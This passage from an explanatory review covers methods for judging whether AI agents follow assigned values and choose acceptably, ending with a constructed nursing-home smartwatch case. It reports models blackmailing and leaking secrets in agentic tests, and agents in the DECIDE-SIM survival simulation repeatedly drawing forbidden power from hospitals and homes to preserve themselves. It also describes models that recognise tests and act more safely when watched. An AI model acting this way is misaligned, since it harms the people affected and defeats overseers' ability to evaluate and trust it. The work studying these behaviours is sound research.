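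In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came mainly from a gap in training. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar role the model relied on patterns from its earlier training, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An easy extra check for a value profile may therefore be to change the character's name and job and see whether the priorities stay the same.

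The results are limited because the experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models and the tests cover a finite set of scenarios. The tests also measure misconduct rather than trade-offs, so they could miss an agent that never blackmails anyone but gives speed twice its assigned weight.

### Statements and actions

The last check compares what an agent says about its values with what it does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) first asks a model, as an observer, what is right in a scenario. It then places the model in a matching scenario as the agent and records its action. To test a value profile, an evaluator would instead ask the observer which option the profile favours.

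If the agent names the right option but takes another, it can apply the profile, but something else is influencing its action, such as a goal in its instructions. If it names the wrong option and takes it, it has probably misunderstood the profile. Agreement between an agent's words and actions therefore doesn't show that it is following the values it was given. An agent may also act correctly but explain itself badly, which makes its explanations a poor guide for adjusting the weights.

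Good answers in a test are weak evidence of good conduct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement but sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets once they had autonomy and conflicting goals. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' answers to a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values with their decisions in written scenarios. The average correlation was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so people also show this kind of gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the size of the gap can depend on the way researchers ask the questions.

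Dong and colleagues made a closer comparison by turning their tasks into multiple-choice questions. For the five moral foundations, tau between a model's answers and its actions was 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 put fairness fourth when it answered questions and first when it acted. Some of the gap may come from options the agent never considered, because it had to discover the alternatives as it worked, whereas the questions listed them.

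*Teaching Values to Machines* asks whether a value prompt affects behaviour in the way that values do in people. The researchers told seven models to hold each of Schwartz's ten values in turn. The models completed a values questionnaire and five tests of behaviour, and the researchers calculated how strongly each value went with each behaviour. They then correlated this table of links with the corresponding table from human studies:

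| Test of behaviour | Average match with people |
|---|---|
| Charity game with real trade-offs between self-interest and giving | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.64 |
| Choice of charitable causes | 0.45 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

The average match ranged from 0.46 for Llama-3-8B to 0.68 for Qwen3-235B. The relations among the ten values also resembled those in people, with similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.88.

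The form of the profile mattered too. When the models received a completed values questionnaire instead of a description, the average match with human behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The match fell from 0.56 to 0.17 for Qwen3-235B but rose slightly for GPT-OSS-120B. A designer who supplies a profile as questionnaire answers should check that the model can use it.

Apart from the charity game, the "behaviour" in this study consists of answers about what the simulated person is like or would do, which are closer to statements than to actions. The match score, like tau, also ignores strength, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every link between a value and a behaviour were twice as strong in the models as in people. As with the CVA agents, resembling people is a different goal from following a profile.

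## Judging whether the resulting choices are ethically acceptable

An agent can pass every test of whether it follows its value system and still act wrongly. If a delivery company gives its robot a weight of 0.95 on speed and 0.05 on pedestrian safety, a robot that forces people off the pavement is following its value system correctly. Judging such weights requires an outside standard, which can come from experts, the public or moral theory. Some researchers instead score simulated runs and ask whether the scores make moral sense. Others offer the agent a forbidden option and see whether it takes it.

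### Expert verdicts

Medical ethicists have published detailed answers to many dilemmas, so a designer can compare an agent's choices with theirs. Pontier and Hoorn (2012) did this in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*. They took six cases from a book by the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In each, a patient refuses treatment, and the carer can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Both options get a score from −1 to 1 on three principles, and the program picks the higher total:

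$$\text{morality} = 1 \times \text{autonomy} + 0.74 \times \text{non-maleficence} + 0.52 \times \text{beneficence}$$

Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. Their order follows a consensus in medical ethics. A carer should challenge a refusal only if the patient isn't deciding fully autonomously and the refusal would either cause harm or forgo a large benefit. These are the totals from the formula alone:

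| Why the patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear of a life-saving antibiotic | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
| Religious objection to a life-saving antibiotic | 0.76 | −0.26 | Accept |
| Religious objection to an antibiotic that prevents minor complications | 0.13 | 0.37 | Accept |
| False rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
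| Denial of a cancer that chemotherapy would slow by a few months | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| Resignation to a facial growth that safe surgery would remove | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

The formula gets five of the six cases right and fails on the second. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives an option 2 extra points if it has the maximum score on autonomy. Accepting the religious refusal then scores 1.74, and the formula gets all six cases right.

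No choice of weights could have replaced the extra rule. If autonomy has a weight of 1, the other two weights must add up to more than 1 to get the cancer case right, but less than 0.75 to get the second case right. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, and no weighted sum of these scores can express that.

The match in all six cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pontier and Hoorn took the scores from the same ethicists' analysis, added the rule to fit the second case and tested no new cases. The answer in the last case would also reverse if the weight on beneficence fell below 0.5. Pontier and Hoorn themselves point out that a competent patient's request for euthanasia would get the same scores as the religious refusal, yet euthanasia is illegal in many countries. They add that the religious patient may be under pressure from a leader, in which case the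 refusal isn't fully autonomous and the answer changes.

Matching verdicts are also weak evidence of the reasons behind them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. Anyone can inspect the reasons in a formula, but a language model may give the expected verdict because its training data included Buchanan and Brock. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from the reproduction of patterns in training data the *facsimile problem*. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading more than the verdict, by checking whether a model identifies the morally relevant features, weights them, explains why they matter, reaches a coherent judgement and notices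 when it needs more information.

### What the public sees and accepts

For the Bangor University doctoral thesis *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, Headleand (2016) showed members of the public videos of simulated crowds. The characters flee a danger, such as an explosion, through narrow exits. Occasionally one gets hurt, turns red and slows to a fifth of its speed until another character touches it. Each crowd mixes three behaviours: egoism (looking after oneself), altruism (helping others, even to one's own detriment) and utilitarianism (doing what benefits the group). The dominant behaviour has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.15 each.

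In the first experiment, 51 people watched six videos and said which theory each crowd followed. They were right about 65% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Adding simulated emotions made the characters more believable but hardly changed how often viewers identified the theory. In the second experiment, 78 people watched four videos, one of which showed a control crowd without any ethical behaviour:

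| Crowd | Viewers who identified it | Average believability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 62% | 3.9 |
| Utilitarian | 58% | 3.6 |
| Altruist | 56% | 3.1 |
| No ethical behaviour | 62% | 1.9 |

People can apparently recognise a moral outlook from movement alone, but nobody in these experiments said whether the behaviour was acceptable. Headleand wanted convincing characters for games and films, so the experiments asked about believability. Participants rated the egoist crowd, which tended to leave its injured behind, as the most believable. A designer who used these ratings to measure ethics would therefore choose the egoists.

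The word "ethical" also confused people. A third of the viewers thought the egoist crowd was most likely the one without ethical motives, and one commented that looking out for oneself isn't ethical. In the first experiment, a viewer took the egoists for utilitarians because leaving the injured let everyone else escape more easily. The viewers were whoever answered online, mostly in Britain. An evaluator could reuse such videos with a plainer question, such as "Should they have stopped to help?"

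In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked people when it is acceptable to jump a queue. They invented 25 reasons for doing so at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security. One customer has dropped a spoon and wants another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich. The analysis covers 301 people, recruited online, who each considered one of the three places and answered yes or no to whether jumping the queue was acceptable in each scenario. Participants also estimated how much better or worse off the queue-jumper and the people waiting would be, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

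Approval varied by degrees from one scenario to the next, which doesn't fit a strict ban, since that would have produced a unanimous "no" everywhere. It also doesn't fit a ban with an exception for people who don't want the main service, such as the man with the spoon, since that would have split the scenarios into two clean groups. The verdicts were most closely related to estimates of what would happen if everyone did the same, while the estimated benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable influence. An agent that adds the queue-jumper's gain to everyone else's losses would therefore count something the respondents seem to have ignored.

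Awad and colleagues built a model that predicted 79% of individual verdicts from the scenario and the person's own estimates. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, was equally accurate. An agent that relied on either would mispredict about one verdict in five, even for a familiar rule with low stakes. The researchers hope their approach extends to other rules but have tested only this one. They warn that sensitive uses such as health care would need careful modelling.

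### What people value and what is right

A designer can use a survey to find out how many people would object to a choice, but not whether they would be right. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that no description of what people do or believe implies, by itself, what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call this the *is-ought gap*. Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrated the problem when it learned to talk from Twitter users and began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks.

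A designer can get from what people value to what machines ought to do by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, but that premise is a moral claim that needs its own defence. Learning only from unbiased people doesn't help either, because the designer needs a moral standard to decide who is unbiased. Kim and colleagues cite research in which irrelevant factors swayed the intuitions of professional ethicists as much as those of lay people. The argument applies to every weight that researchers estimate from behaviour or questionnaires, however accurate the estimate.

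Kim and colleagues still give observation a role. They start from an *action plan*, which is an action together with the agent's reasons for it. A moral principle then implies a *test proposition*, a statement that has to be true if the plan is ethical, and observation shows whether it is true. Under their generalisation principle, the test proposition is

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

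where $C$ stands for the reasons, $A$ for the action, $P$ for "it is physically possible that" and $\Diamond_a$ for "agent $a$ can rationally believe that". In words, the agent must be able to believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while the reasons still hold for the agent.

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan would fail. Similarly, an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip just to arrive sooner relies on other ambulances not doing the same, because if they all did, drivers would start to ignore sirens. A survey could confirm how shopkeepers or drivers would react, and the principle makes those reactions morally relevant.

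The generalisation principle resembles the question about everyone jumping the queue, but the two can give different answers. Awad and colleagues asked whether people would be worse off, whereas the principle tests whether the reasons would still make sense.

The second principle, utility, requires a plan to produce at least as much total benefit as any alternative that passes the other two principles. This judgment depends on local expectations. For example, pulling out into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it but may be acceptable where drivers make allowances.

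The third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids plans that the agent must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Not all coercion violates this principle. For example, a man starts to cross the road to catch a bus without noticing an oncoming car, and a bystander drags him out of its path. The bystander doesn't interfere with the man's plan, because his plan was to cross if no cars were coming.

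The last example in the article is less convincing. A pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver in front must brake. They argue that not braking is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, while braking is compatible with those of the driver behind, because a crash might not happen, "even if this is improbable". On that reasoning, braking would pass the autonomy test even if it carried a 95% risk of killing the driver behind. Because only one option is left, they never apply the utility test, which would count that risk.

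The result also depends on how someone describes the reasons. Kim and colleagues concede that a real thief's reasons would be more complicated and might include, for example, that the shop can easily bear the loss. They aim only to show how principles and observation can work together, not to prove their principles. The method also needs explicit plans, so it suits an agent that follows readable rules much better than one whose policy is a neural network.

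### Scoring runs and questioning the score

Designers can state a principle more easily than they can foresee what a device will do in a crowded building. In *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023) propose that designers simulate a device many times, score each run on several values, and then question both the scores and the device. Their example is a smartwatch for people with dementia. When a wearer gets lost in a nursing home, the watch suggests which way to go, and it calls a nurse after a number of failed suggestions set by the designer.

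The simulation uses the floor plan of a real nursing home and bases residents' wrong turns on observations of eight people with dementia. After 1,809 runs, the first measure of safety gave the absurd result that calling a nurse immediately was less safe than waiting for five failed suggestions. The measure counted all the time a resident was disoriented as unsafe, including time spent walking beside a nurse.

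Schicktanz and colleagues changed their measure of safety to count only the time a resident was disoriented and alone. Calling a nurse at once then became safer than waiting, as one would expect. Safety also came into conflict with fairness, which they measure by the time nurses have left for other kinds of care. The longer the watch waits before calling, the more time nurses have and the less safe residents are. Residents were less safe with nurses and no watch than with any setting of the watch, because the nurses first had to notice that someone was lost.

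A designer can vary the device's policy, the simulated people or the definitions of the values to see which of these the conclusion depends on. Schicktanz and colleagues leave the final judgement to people, and say their model is so simple that it has little practical significance for designing a real watch. They also keep each resident's values constant, although dementia and experience with the device can change those values.

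The researchers noticed the faulty measure because its result contradicted common sense. They would probably have missed a faulty measure that gave a plausible result. In their own interviews, some people with dementia wanted directions but didn't want the watch to inform anyone else, while others accepted any technology that stopped them from wandering. Calling a nurse may be right for the second group and wrong for the first, but neither score accounts for this difference.

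### Forbidden options

An evaluator can check whether an agent commits one clearly wrong act instead of scoring everything it does. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) does this with DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which four copies of the same language model try to survive for 13 turns. Each copy loses one unit of power per turn. The copies can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, give power to each other or take 10 units from a grid. According to the prompt, the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and using it is forbidden and does direct harm to people.

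The researchers tested 11 models in 570 runs at low, medium and high resource levels. At the medium and high levels, every agent starts with enough power to survive without taking any. At the low level, everyone survives if each agent draws 2.5 units from the battery.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never used the grid. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B used it heavily, up to 36 times in a run. Qwen averaged 19.7 uses when resources were high and 31.3 when they were low. Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly when resources were scarce.

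Qwen's 31 uses yielded over 300 units of power when the group was only 10 short, so need explains little of this behavior. The models may have been collecting power as if it were points in a game, which is a fault in an agent, but a different one from acting out of desperation.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried a remedy on two of the worst models. After each violation, the program sent the agent a message that the agent felt guilty. With low resources, Qwen had 6.9 violations per run with this feedback, compared with 20.8 when the same moral directives were part of the prompt instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash had about 8 violations either way with low resources, and with high resources both models did better with the prompt. These other results don't support Mohammadi and Yavari's general conclusion that the feedback works much better than a prompt.

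The evaluators defined the violation in advance and labelled it clearly, so the test can't detect a wrong that nobody listed. Passing it also doesn't prove good conduct, since fewer than half of the agents in the well-behaved groups survived, although sharing would have saved them all. The models are also old. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers a newer and broader test, with 1,000 cases in which an AI can preserve itself by harming society. An absolute prohibition works best as a minimum standard, alongside a method for comparing the permitted options.

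### Judging an agent by its own values

An evaluation is circular if it tests the agent against the standard the designer used to build it. Such an evaluation would miss the reversed fairness formula in uHelp. The test on the six medical cases is partly circular because the ethicists supplied both the scores and the answers. Using a language model to grade other models raises a similar problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls it a bootstrapping problem, because the judge needs the ability that the test is meant to measure.

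It is best to judge an agent's choices by a standard separate from the agent's objective. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 simulated dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Each dilemma comes with a ranked list of moral norms, and the program scores compliance with them separately from success at the task. Existing methods for training safe agents showed clear weaknesses on these dilemmas.

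Separating the norms from the task lets a critic replace them and score the same behaviour again. It doesn't make the norms correct, because whoever wrote them could still be wrong. A team with less time can ask someone who didn't build the agent to write the standard for judging its choices before seeing any results.

### Judges who disagree

Pontier and Hoorn mention a hospital robot that staff on a post-natal ward loved and staff on a cancer ward found so rude that they kicked it. Physicians also disagree about more serious matters. Some of the 50 clinical dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) sharply divided a panel of American physicians, but language models gave highly consistent answers even to those. Most of the models' priorities fell within the physicians' range, but a single model that advised every patient would apply the same priorities to all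 of them.

When judges disagree, an evaluator can conclude less from any one of them, though there may still be a right answer. If nearly everyone condemns a choice, the designer should have to explain it or change it. If opinion is divided, the evaluator should report the split instead of marking the minority's answer as an error. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models matched human judgements where people agreed but failed to reproduce the range of opinion where they didn't, so models are a poor substitute for human judges on divisive cases.

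An evaluator can also test contested cases without deciding who is right. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* checks whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. If changing a patient's name changes the answer, the model has a fault whatever the right answer is, but an agent with consistently bad judgement would pass this kind of test.

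### What a simulation leaves out

In the simulated fire, the occupants could wait indefinitely without coming to harm, so the scores could not show that evacuating them last was wrong. Written scenarios have a related problem, because whoever writes them decides which facts to mention. Kilov and colleagues criticise tests that highlight the morally relevant features, since noticing those features is much of the difficulty in real life. *Position* (2026) adds that tests should check whether models can work out what their moral commitments require in practice.

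Small changes to a test scenario can also change an agent's choices. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents shared a limited resource. How readily they sacrificed each other or themselves depended on how scarce the resource was and on a single sentence of framing. Evaluators who each tried only one wording could reach very different conclusions about the same model's character.

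Schicktanz and colleagues have the strongest defence of simulation. They use it to find out what a definition of safety implies, not to predict what will happen in a nursing home, so it can reveal a faulty definition even if the simulated corridor is unrealistic. A claim that the watch is safe for real residents needs a realistic model and a supervised trial. Simulations are also better at revealing faults than at ruling them out, because one bad run is enough to show that the agent can go wrong, while even a thousand good runs cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

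### Agents that recognise the test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, whereas a program that only multiplies scores by weights can't unless something in its input differs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but the effect varies. In one study of open-weight models, adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on their answers.

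An agent's value profile may affect whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes questioning AI characters about a series of moral scenarios. The character designed to be wary of exploitation complained of a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was cataloguing its ethical framework. Each character answered each question only once, in one long conversation, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that evaluators should record how often each profile recognises the test, because profiles that differ only in suspicion could otherwise seem to differ in ethics.

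Making tests more realistic helps, but models may recognise a test without mentioning it. It is better to compare test results with records of ordinary work and, where safe, to place some test cases within that work. Even bad behaviour in an obvious test is ambiguous, since a model may take power from a fictional hospital because it treats the scenario as a game.

### One choice, several verdicts

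The following case and all its numbers are constructed. Ruth has mild dementia and wears a smartwatch in her nursing home. On a day when she was clear-headed, she agreed to directions but asked that the watch not tell anyone when she gets lost. Today she is looking for the garden, and three suggestions have failed. The watch weights safety at 0.6 and autonomy at 0.4:

| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Total |
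|---|---|---|---|
| Keep giving directions | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Call a nurse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Lock the outer doors and keep giving directions | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.68** |

The watch locks the doors, which is faithful to its weights. Five evaluations of the same choice give these results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five ethicists | Three would keep giving directions, because Ruth was competent when she made her request. Two would call a nurse. |
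| 100 residents and relatives | 72 would call a nurse. |
| Autonomy principle | Locking the doors blocks her plan to reach the garden, and calling a nurse goes against her request. Only giving directions passes. |
| 1,000 simulated runs | She is lost and alone for an average of 12 minutes with directions, 11 with locked doors and 3 with a nurse. |
| List of forbidden acts | Locking a resident in without consent is on the list. The other two options are not. |

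The designer should remove the option of locking the doors, since no method favours it and two rule it out. The designer should also find out why it scored 0.5 on autonomy. Perhaps the grounding checked whether the watch had told anyone about Ruth but not whether she could leave. If so, the same error would affect other choices.

Without that option, the watch calls a nurse. The designer could make it keep giving directions by lowering the weight on safety below 0.5, but that would only replace one contested answer with another. The disagreement depends on whether Ruth meant "never tell anyone" or "don't tell anyone unless I'm in danger", so it is more useful to find out which she meant. If she meant the second, calling a nurse once she is in danger fits her plan, just as dragging the man out of the road fit his. Staff can ask her on a good day and record the answer as a condition in the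 watch's rules.

If she did mean "never", her wishes really do conflict with her safety, and more simulated runs won't change that. The designer can still look for another option, such as a fenced garden with a clearly marked path, where getting lost is less dangerous. Until a better option is found, the nursing home has to decide with Ruth and her family how long the watch should wait. The home should record who made the decision and why, and review the decision as her condition changes.
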